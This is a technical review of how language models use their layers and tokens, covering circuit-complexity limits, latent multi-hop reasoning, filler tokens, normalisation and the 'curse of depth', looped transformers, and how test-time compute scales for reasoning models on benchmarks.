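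He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ran a similar experiment with shallower models. A model with 2 layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, one with 4 layers about 30, and one with 8 layers about 110. The last figure may be too low because the longest inputs had only 128 rearrangements. These models did up to 14 steps per layer, so they must have learned to combine steps in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives about 31 rearrangements for 8 layers. Both teams trained their models to give the result at every position, yet their figures for 8 layers differ by a factor of more than three, so the number of layers alone does not reliably predict what a trained model can do.

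### Why the theorems don't show how models use their layers

The TC0 theorem holds for any fixed number of layers, whether 2 or 2,000. It would still hold if the upper half of a model did nothing, so we can't use it to determine whether Csordás and colleagues are right that later layers mainly refine an existing answer.

The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out, so a transformer may solve short instances easily. Most of the theorems concern the worst case, so a model could fail on some rare inputs and still be right almost every time.

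He and colleagues address the last point by defining a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on randomly drawn inputs. For long series in A5, the ceiling is the accuracy of guessing, 1/60 or about 1.7 percent, again assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1. They prove that a model can't beat the ceiling if its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question. Their small transformers scored 100 percent on A5 with a chain, even for series of 128, but between 1.5 and 1.9 percent with the chain replaced.

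But trained models often fall short of what their depth allows. For another group of 60 elements, a shallow circuit can solve the task at any length, so the accuracy ceiling is 100 percent, but He and colleagues' models reached only 25 percent on long inputs without a chain. He and colleagues also trained models to write only every k-th intermediate result, so that each written step had to combine k rearrangements, and all of these models did no better than guessing. When k is small, a lack of layers can't be the reason, because 4-layer models without a chain could follow about 30 rearrangements.

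The same problem affects the test of open models by He and colleagues. They described A5 to Qwen3 models as the rotations of an object, with a table of what each rotation does. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B gave the correct final orientation 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. Without one, no model exceeded 3 percent at any length. They take this as confirmation of their theory, but four lookups should fit easily into Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, and the models did just as badly on groups to which the theory's limit does not apply. The models probably never learned to do this kind of lookup without writing out the steps.

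### Combining facts without writing them down

Most research on what language models do in one pass has used questions that combine two facts. Researchers call this *latent multi-hop reasoning* because the model never writes down the intermediate result. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year.

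In early tests, models showed clear signs of the first lookup but much weaker signs of the second, and larger models improved only at the first. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) traced such failures to the second lookup coming too late in the stack. Suppose a 40-layer model can retrieve facts about cities only in layers 10 to 25, but doesn't work out which city the question is about until layer 28. None of the 12 remaining layers can retrieve the fact it needs. If the model wrote down the city's name, layers 10 to 25 could process it on the next pass.

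A model therefore can't always use its spare layers. This may also be why Li, Li and Zhou could improve the answers of pretrained models by repeating some layers, since a lookup that fails the first time may work when the layer runs again.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, though. Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe two other ways to get one in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model may associate "Scarlett Johansson" with "United States" because it saw them together in training, or it may guess a common answer. Of the 13 Summer Games from 1948 to 1996, the United States hosted two and no other country hosted more than one, so the United States is the best guess if the model doesn't know the year. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared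 together in the training data.

Invented facts rule out these shortcuts more completely. Suppose we teach a model that Orla, a fictional person, lives in Portugal, and then ask for the capital of the country where Orla lives. The model can't have seen "Orla" and "Lisbon" together, so if it reliably answers correctly, it must be combining the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other real, but failed when both were invented. Both cases take two lookups, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. The way a model stores a fact seems to matter, and a fact learned in brief fine-tuning may not be available in the layers where the second lookup happens.

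### Mathematics without written steps

Recent models can solve many math problems without writing out any steps. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, answer relatively easy competition problems immediately, and it got 45 percent right.

He et al. let four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler and forced the models to answer. On 500 MATH problems, the models solved between 13 and 33 percent, and the largest did best. Each model's accuracy was 52 to 60 percentage points lower than with its chain intact. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME24 and 69 on AIME25.

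A pass through 64 layers is itself serial computation of limited length, so He and colleagues go too far when they describe the problems that a model still solves as needing no serial computation. The scores may also be too low, because a model trained to think before answering may do worse than it could when it has to answer at once. Or they may be too high, because the MATH problems have been public for years and the model may remember some of the answers. Memory probably contributed little on the AIME problems, where Qwen3-32B scored zero when shuffling the tokens made its chain of thought useless.

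Shuffling whole sentences instead changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points in any of the models. The order of the steps could still matter while the model is writing them, because the researchers shuffled the sentences only after the model had done the work in order, and one of the sentences usually contained the answer. When Qwen3-32B had to answer AIME24 problems from only the first half of its chain, it got 33 percent right, and the answer had already appeared in that half for 38 percent of the problems. The final pass seems mostly to read off a result that is already in the chain.

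### Filler tokens and repeated problems

*Filler tokens* are tokens placed before the answer that take almost no computation to produce, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 upwards. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) also counts repeating the question as filler. The model can process filler tokens in parallel, as it does a prompt. Each one adds a position where every layer can compute something, and the final position can use the results. But the longest chain of layers from the question to the answer stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that even with a polynomial number of filler tokens, a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0.

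"Let's Think Dot by Dot" reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common benchmarks with and without filler tokens, but cautions that larger models might behave differently. Greenblatt's results suggest that they do. Filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45 to 51 percent (p = 4 × 10^−7), and repeating the problem statement many times had a similar effect.

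One possible explanation is that the filler changes how the model interprets the prompt, for example by suggesting that the question is hard. Rewording or removing the description of the filler changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out an effect of the filler text itself.

If the gain does come from extra computation, then Opus 4.5 already had enough layers for the additional problems it solved, but too few positions at which to use those layers. Extra positions could let the model try several approaches at once, or keep more intermediate results for later layers to combine. Repeating the problem also lets the model process the numbers again with the question already in context. As the pointer example shows, this can let a model finish a sequential task in fewer layers.

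This spare capacity is different from the underused late layers that Csordás and colleagues describe. Filler gives every layer more positions to work on, so we can't tell from the gain which layers had been underused. Researchers could test this by skipping late layers with and without filler. If skipping them at only the filler positions removes the gain, those layers were doing useful computation there.

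The gain from filler is also modest. Opus 4.5 missed 55 percent of the problems without filler, and filler reduced that share by about a ninth. The problems it still missed may need more sequential steps than one pass allows, or knowledge and methods that the model lacks. Filler seems to help open models even less. He and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with filler still scored 3 percent or below, even on the groups that parallel computation can solve, where extra positions could in principle have helped.

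Memorised answers complicate the results for Opus 4.5 too. If some of the competition problems were in its training data, its 45 percent would partly reflect memory, and repeating a problem might make a partly memorised answer easier to retrieve. A fairer test would use newly written problems, or old ones with changed numbers, and vary the number of dependent steps separately from the number of independent ones. If filler adds only parallel computation, it should help most when a problem has many independent parts, and least when each step depends on the previous result and no shortcut exists.

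## Training and design changes meant to make every layer count

Late layers may do little for any of three reasons. The architecture could leave them too weak to change the running vector much. Because the training objective scores the prediction of every token, it could reward refining probabilities more than working out answers. And the training text may contain too few tokens that take a long computation to predict. Researchers have tried changing all three, and the results give some idea of which is responsible.

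### How the running vector outgrows late layers

Most current models use *pre-layer normalisation* (Pre-LN), in which each sublayer rescales a copy of the running vector before processing it but does not rescale the vector itself. The vector's length therefore grows with roughly the square root of the number of layers, as described earlier, so a late layer that adds as much as an early one changes the vector proportionally less.

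To overwrite the combined output of 64 earlier layers, a layer would need an output vector about eight times as long as a typical one. Larger weights could produce such an output, but weight decay discourages them by shrinking the weights slightly at every training step. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that models get around this with the gain, a learned multiplier in each normalisation step. Weight decay therefore makes it harder for late layers to have a large effect, but doesn't rule it out.

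The growth also makes late layers less sensitive to their input. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, start from the derivative of a sublayer's output with respect to its input:

derivative = I + (derivative of the sublayer's function) × (derivative of the normalisation)

I is the identity matrix, which on its own would describe a layer that passes changes on unchanged. Normalisation divides the vector by the spread of its entries, σ, so the second term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ. If σ grows from 1 to 10, the same change in the running vector changes the sublayer's input a tenth as much. Sun and colleagues call the resulting weakness of late layers the *curse of depth*.

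Their abstract says that the variance, σ², grows exponentially with depth. But the formula they derive gives slower growth:

σ²(l) ∝ (1 + 1/σ(1)) × (1 + 1/σ(2)) × … × (1 + 1/σ(l − 1))

Each factor gets closer to 1 as σ grows. A layer raises the variance by 10 percent when σ = 10, but by only 2 percent when σ = 50. Under this formula, the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth. Late layers are then weaker than early ones, but the argument that very deep layers nearly copy their input requires the variance to grow exponentially.

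To test whether Pre-LN is responsible, Sun and colleagues trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. One used Pre-LN, and the other used the original transformer's *post-layer normalisation* (Post-LN), which rescales the running vector itself after each addition and so stops it from growing. In the Pre-LN model, the late layers hardly changed the vector's direction, and removing them did little harm. In the Post-LN model, the same was true of the early layers, and the late ones mattered more.

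Normalisation therefore affects which layers look idle. But Post-LN doesn't seem to have made better use of the whole stack, because perplexity at this size was almost the same with Pre-LN (26.73) and Post-LN (26.95). The removal test was also rather insensitive, because the smaller models had little accuracy to lose. It measured accuracy on easy science questions, and even a 250-million-parameter Pre-LN model answered only 40 percent correctly after fine-tuning.

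### Scaling down the layers' inputs

Sun and colleagues propose a simple remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of both sublayers in layer l by 1/√l. The input is half as large at layer 4 and an eighth as large at layer 64. This adds no parameters, and it lowered perplexity at every size they tested:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pre-LN | Pre-LN with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
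| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate run with 7 billion parameters, scaling reduced the training loss from 2.69 to 2.50 (perplexity from 14.7 to 12.2). However, this run used only 20 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. Developers train models of this size on trillions of tokens, and the gap might not persist through that much training.

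The baseline in the table is also weaker than it could be. Scaled initialisation, an older method that gives some weights smaller starting values in deeper models, lowered perplexity to 26.04 at 130 million parameters and 20.98 at 250 million. These reductions are 71 and 60 percent as large as those from LayerNorm Scaling. But in a 1-billion-parameter model from the OLMo family, LayerNorm Scaling clearly outperformed scaled initialisation, with a perplexity of 17.28 against 19.30.

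It is less clear that the gain comes from stronger late layers. Suppose each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, so that layer l adds a vector of length 1/√l. After 79 layers the running vector has a length of about 2.2, compared with 8.9 without scaling. Layer 80 then adds a vector of length 0.11, which is 5 percent of the running vector, compared with 11 percent without scaling. The remedy therefore makes a late layer's share smaller at the start of training, so any benefit to late layers must come from how the weights adapt during training.

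Results conflict on whether scaling makes late layers contribute more. In Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model, removing late layers hurt performance more with scaling than without it, and neighbouring layers differed more from each other. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth. With LayerNorm Scaling, the loss rose beyond 96 layers. With plain Pre-LN, it kept falling up to 256 layers, more than three times the depth of Llama 3.1 70B, and rose only at 512. So adding layers still helped Pre-LN models at that depth, even though their late layers are weak. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping what the layers add, had the lowest loss at every depth.

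Other designs change where the normalisation happens. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large dense model, also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the running vector, with a gain that starts out smaller in deeper models. This was mainly to keep training stable. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for returning to Post-LN because it keeps the learning signal strong in deep layers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Post-LN models with 250 million or more parameters failed to train properly. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* attributes such failures to how Post-LN mixes the old vector with the new output before normalising, and changes the mixing to prevent them.

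### Changing the training instead

A Pre-LN model can also learn to use its late layers more without a change to its final architecture. In *depth growing*, training starts with a shallow model and adds layers as it proceeds. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* uses the depth score of Csordás and colleagues to compare these models with ones that had all their layers from the start. At 360 million parameters, the grown models had higher scores in all but one comparison. This is evidence against the idea that Pre-LN alone keeps late layers idle.

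The effect of a design change can also depend on how the model is trained. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) finds that Pre-LN and Post-LN perform almost equally well when all layers train together, but that Post-LN does better when the model grows in stages.

Csordás and colleagues tested the objective and the architecture together on the arithmetic part of DeepMind Math, a collection of automatically generated problems. They trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch, using either a standard transformer or MoEUT (mixture-of-experts universal transformer), which reuses the same layers at different depths. This reuse makes a skill learned at one depth available at the others, whereas each layer of a standard transformer has to learn a skill itself before it can apply it.

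They trained each design in two ways. In one, the model learned to predict the question as well as the answer. In the other, only the answer counted. The numbers in a question are hard to predict, so a model that has to predict them spends capacity on matching their distribution, although it has nothing to work out. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the models scored:

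| | Trained on question and answer | Trained on answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Sharing layers, as MoEUT does, helped only when the model did not have to predict the question. When it had to predict the question, MoEUT scored below the standard transformer even though it seemed to use more of its depth, so using more depth does not by itself make a model more accurate.

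The experiment also suggests why late layers are weak. All four models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the standard ones did so with Pre-LN and, in one case, the ordinary training objective. The standard models differed from Llama mainly in size and in being trained only on arithmetic, so the training text is a likely cause. Most tokens on the web need no long calculation, so a model gains little by learning to do one. The evidence is thin, however, because it rests on the four examples mentioned earlier.

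Training on answers alone may also have to start early. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model that way, its use of depth didn't change. Developers can't easily apply the same change to pretraining, because ordinary text isn't divided into questions and answers.

### How a looped transformer works

Looped transformers take the idea of shared layers further, because the number of repetitions can change after training. Many of them process a token in three stages:

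1. A few input layers run once and turn the text into vectors.
2. A shared block of layers runs r times. Before each loop, the model mixes the output of the input layers back into the running vector, so that the original text stays available.
3. A few output layers run once and produce the probabilities.

With two input layers, a shared block of four layers run four times, and two output layers, the model stores 8 layers but applies 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20.

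If the model always trained with four loops, it might fail with eight. A common way to prevent this is to draw a new number of loops at random for each training step, so that the shared block learns to work at many depths. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts OLMo-2 1B, a pretrained standard model, into the three-part form and continues training it this way.

The model also needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rules are to run a fixed number of loops or to stop once a further loop hardly changes the prediction. The model can also learn when to stop, as in Ouro, a 2025 family of looped models. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes Ouro's method as entropy-regularised adaptive computation, meaning training discourages the model from putting all its probability on a single stopping point. In Mixture-of-Recursions, another 2025 design, each token gets its own number of loops.

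Stopping after fewer loops is a form of early exit. It should work better here than in an ordinary transformer because the output layers were trained on vectors from different numbers of loops. But a rule that stops once the prediction settles has the same problem as the settling layer, described earlier. An unpredictable name might get more loops than a hard step in a calculation, so a varying number of loops doesn't prove that harder problems use more of them.

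### What the loops add

On artificial tasks, loops can replace separate layers almost completely. Saunshi and Dikkala find in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that looped models match standard ones that apply the same number of layers. A single layer, looped often enough, added 32 numbers with 99.6 percent accuracy and followed a chain of 32 hops through a text with 99.5 percent accuracy. Longer chains do use more loops in such tasks, and each extra loop let the looped models mentioned earlier follow a longer chain of learned facts.

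*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* also reports results for language models of about 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. A 12-layer model looped twice predicted text worse than a 24-layer model, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, but it solved 34.3 percent of mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3 percent for the 24-layer model. One plausible explanation is that the looped model has about half as many layer weights for storing facts, and storing facts matters more for predicting text than for working through a problem.

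Larger looped models followed. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and runs up to 32 loops in its usual configuration. Its scores rise with more loops, especially in mathematics and programming. Ouro comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and uses four loops. According to *Looped World Models*, it performs like standard models two to three times its size.

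But four loops also take about four times as much computation as one. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the larger Ouro model should be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of about 112 billion. By that standard, a four-loop model that matches standard models only two to three times its size does worse than a standard model using the same computation.

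### Loops and layers at equal compute

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this loss directly. They trained models with one, two, four or eight loops and shrank the shared block as the number of loops rose, so that every model applied 20 layers to each token. They then fitted one formula to all 116 runs:

loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_shared)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

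N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_shared the number in the shared block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much looping helps, from 0, where the extra loops add nothing, to 1, where running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four loops of one block are therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 different blocks. The value of each further loop falls quickly:

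| Loop | Value added, in separate blocks | Cost, in separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.38 | 1 |
| Third and fourth | 0.26 each | 1 each |
| Fifth to eighth | 0.18 each | 1 each |

At equal training compute, the models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than standard models, or a perplexity 5 to 8 percent higher. The gap was about the same in a run with roughly 20 times the compute of the largest of the 116 runs.

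The value of a loop depends on the design, though. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 with *hyperconnections*, which replace the single residual stream between loops with two parallel ones and learn how to mix them. Models with two loops then matched or beat the standard model at some budgets, though the comparison somewhat favours looping because the standard model kept its single stream. A common training shortcut, which sends the learning signal back through only the last loops, reduced φ to 0.38. Huginn was trained with a similar shortcut, so its results may understate what its loops could do.

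Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that looped models can outperform standard ones. Their largest model, Loopie-20B, runs every layer twice and uses 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters per token. They compared it with a standard model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. The looped model was behind at first but overtook the standard one after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens. Loopie also outperformed the standard model in four comparisons between smaller models.

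They matched the two models by training time, however, not by the number of operations. Storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets each chip process larger batches and work more efficiently. Loopie could therefore do about 42 percent more computation in its layers in the same time. This benefits anyone paying for training, but it doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, who held the number of operations constant. By the same estimate, Loopie also needs about 42 percent more operations per token when it answers a query, and larger training batches don't help there.

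Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because further loops brought less improvement for the compute they used, consistent with the falling values in the table above.

Looping also helps when training text is scarce, probably because sharing weights limits overfitting. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares a looped model of 97 million parameters with a 48-layer standard model that uses the same compute at inference. The looped model scored 76.2 percent on BLiMP, a test of grammar, and the 48-layer model scored 70.8 percent. But the shallowest standard model scored 75.2 percent, so most of the gap comes from the deep model doing badly. Deeper standard models had lower training loss but worse BLiMP scores, which suggests that they overfitted. These results are only weak evidence about whether the looped model used its depth for longer computations.

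### Whether extra loops only refine the answer

Looping changes the architecture but usually leaves the objective and the training text unchanged. If the objective and text cause late layers to mostly refine a prediction, late loops may do the same. Csordás and colleagues call looped methods "fundamentally flawed" if the pretraining objective is the cause, but a possible solution if the architecture is.

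The 12-layer model looped twice offers some evidence against the objection. If its second loop had only made the probabilities more accurate, the benefit should have appeared mainly in perplexity, but it appeared in word problems. However, the model it was compared with also applied 24 layers, so the comparison shows that sharing weights can help at a given depth, not that the second loop carries out new steps. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on word problems between looped and standard models, although their smaller training budgets may have hidden one.

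The order in which layers repeat also matters. In Huginn and Ouro, the vector passes through a whole block of layers before returning to the first. A fact that the model retrieves near the end of one loop can therefore reach the earlier layers in the next, which could solve the problem of a second lookup that comes too late in the stack. Loopie instead applies layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, so nothing returns to an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues describe each layer's second application as a "local refinement step".

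Loopie's order still did better than the usual one in a direct comparison, once training had passed about 1.2 trillion tokens. So in that comparison, the benefit of looping probably didn't come from sending results back for another lookup. But the score was an average over eight benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Mathematics problems make up only a small part of it, through MMLU, so a benefit for long chains of reasoning could easily have gone unnoticed.

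The same objection applies to models that feed their final vector back as the next input. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested one such method, Coconut, on questions that require several logical steps. They fine-tuned four pretrained models to use Coconut's unwritten steps, then found that removing those steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the GPT-2 model they examined more closely, the final answer already dominated at the first step, so the remaining steps could add little.

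Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task behaved differently from the fine-tuned models. Without the unwritten steps, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent in a two-layer model and from 95.2 to 53.0 percent in an eight-layer one. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since these models had learned to answer after such steps. But Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast in arithmetic between models trained from scratch and a fine-tuned Llama model. Pretrained models may already have shortcuts that make extra steps unnecessary on such tasks, in which case fine-tuning would do little to teach them to use those steps.

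## The view that reasoning models turn extra tokens into accuracy

Coconut's unwritten steps added almost nothing to pretrained models, but He and colleagues' filler experiments showed that written steps matter a great deal. The third view is that reasoning models get their accuracy from these written steps. Each token still passes through the same layers, but the model solves harder problems because it runs those layers more times in a row, on text that already contains part of the solution.

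The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that vary how much a model writes without changing its weights. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran GPT-OSS-20B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model solved 43 percent at its low effort setting and 80 percent at its high one.

### How training produces long chains of thought

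Reinforcement learning suits reasoning best when a program can check the answer, as it can for a math problem with a known solution or for code that comes with tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published such a method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One training step goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
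3. The system works out each attempt's advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely.

The advantage is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

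Training can lengthen the chain even though this reward does not depend on length. If attempts that include a check or a second approach are correct more often, training makes both more common, and they take tokens. DeepSeek applied the method to a base model that had seen no worked examples of this kind of reasoning. During training, the model's answers grew from a few hundred tokens to nearly 10,000 on average, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

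Some of the growth in length may be an artifact of the training method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) points out that DeepSeek's method averages the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer.

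### What the extra tokens do

As explained earlier, a written token carries a result back to the first layer, so a chain of thought can store intermediate results and build on them. It also lets a model check and correct its first answer. Suppose a model is looking for two consecutive whole numbers whose product is 1,332. It tries 35 × 36 and gets 1,260, which is too small, so it tries 36 × 37, which is right. The model can't erase the first attempt, but it can write a different answer later. If it had to answer immediately, it would have no chance to correct the first attempt.

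How much this helps depends on how well the model recognises its mistakes. Say each approach to a problem works with probability p, independently of the others, and the model always accepts a correct result. If it notices a wrong result with probability d and then starts again, with no limit on tokens, its final accuracy is

p / (1 − (1 − p) × d)

With p = 0.3, a model that detects 90 percent of its wrong results reaches 81 percent accuracy, while one that detects only half of them reaches 46 percent, however many tokens it can generate.

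### The first results

In August 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, one of the first systematic studies of test-time compute. They gave MATH problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested two ways of using extra compute. The model either revised its own answer several times in a row or searched among partial solutions scored by a second model trained for that purpose. By choosing the method to suit each question, they matched the accuracy of a system that generates many answers and picks the best, using as little as a quarter of the compute.

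They also compared the model with one about 14 times larger. At equal total compute, the smaller model with extra inference could outperform the larger one on problems that the smaller model sometimes solved without the extra inference. The result depended on how many queries the models would have to answer, because training uses compute once, but every long answer uses more.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74 percent of AIME 2024 problems with one attempt per problem, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model, GPT-4o. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent.

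DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with published weights and a description of its training, which OpenAI had not given for o1. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024.

The same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1* that a model could learn to reason at length from very little data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with chains of thought written by a Gemini model, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Making it continue with "Wait", the method described earlier, raised the score to 56.7 percent. That is just two more problems out of 30, and the benefit had levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Only this second gain clearly came from extra tokens, because the weights did not change during this step.

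### Equal gains from each doubling

OpenAI published a chart with o1 on which accuracy on AIME rises in nearly a straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. Researchers often describe such results with the formula

accuracy = a + b × log2(C)

where C is the compute relative to some starting point, a is the accuracy at that point, and b is the number of points that each doubling adds. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, but the spacing is still readable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a reading of the chart by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, in which 100 times more inference compute took o1 from about 20 to about 80 percent. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 9 points.

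Each additional percentage point of accuracy takes more compute as accuracy rises. If going from 20 to 29 percent takes one extra unit of compute, going from 74 to 83 percent takes 64 extra units.

The straight line also has to bend, because it would otherwise pass 100 percent at about 460 times the starting compute. An S-shaped curve avoids this. One such curve assumes that the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow as C^0.6. Starting from 20 percent, the two give:

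| Compute relative to start | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 36% |
| 16 | 56% | 57% |
| 64 | 74% | 75% |
| 256 | 92% | 87% |
| 1,024 | 110% | 94% |

They are almost identical up to 64 times the starting compute, so a good fit in the middle of the range is weak evidence of what happens near the top.

The line is probably straight in the middle because benchmarks mix problems that need very different amounts of reasoning. If about as many problems become solvable between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens as between 2,000 and 4,000, accuracy rises by about the same amount with each doubling. AIME has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. If a benchmark's problems all needed 3,000 tokens, accuracy would jump suddenly at that length instead. The slope b therefore depends on the benchmark as much as on the model.

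Accuracy can also level off well below 100 percent, for instance because the model misses too many of its own mistakes. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, uses lines to connect each model's scores at different reasoning levels. According to the leaderboard, these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

### One model at several effort levels

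Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens, because the models' training also differs. In Prucs and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 76.7 percent of AIME 2025 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 50.0 percent, but the thinking version may have learned better methods as well as learning to write longer answers. Token counts also don't predict accuracy well across developers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scored both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on its index of general ability, although Astra wrote about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable about 78,000.

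Comparing long and short answers from a single model is misleading in another way. Prucs and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested used more compute on wrong answers than on correct ones. Hard problems lead to both longer answers and more failures, so this doesn't show that writing more causes mistakes.

Many recent models have an effort setting that changes how much they write before answering. Running the same problems at each level keeps both the weights and the problems fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, Prucs and colleagues obtained:

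| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| MATH-500 | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

With one run per problem, the margin of error for a single AIME score is up to about 18 percentage points either way. The rise from 13 problems solved at low effort to 24 at high effort is too large to be chance, and OpenAI's figures rise even more, from 37.1 to 91.7 percent. Scores on the other benchmarks improve little or not at all beyond medium effort.

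According to OpenAI's model card for GPT-OSS, this model averages more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. It uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token, so an answer of that length takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, not counting attention. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example uses about the same number for 1,000 tokens.

Raising effort beyond medium can also bring only a small gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that OpenAI released in July 2026. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks from 55 fields, OpenAI reported a best score of 53.6, only 1.7 points above the score at medium effort.

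GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.82 at low effort and $3.26 at max. At every effort level, Astra had the best score of any model at that cost or less, so its score must have risen with each more expensive level. But at $50 per million, the 27,000 output tokens used at max effort cost $1.35, less than half of the total. Much of the rest presumably pays for reading input.

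### When more effort costs less

Higher effort can even cost less. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and players score higher by solving them in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six effort levels and with two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

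ARC Prize reports the cost of each whole run. The table's cost per game is that figure divided by 55, the number of games given in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

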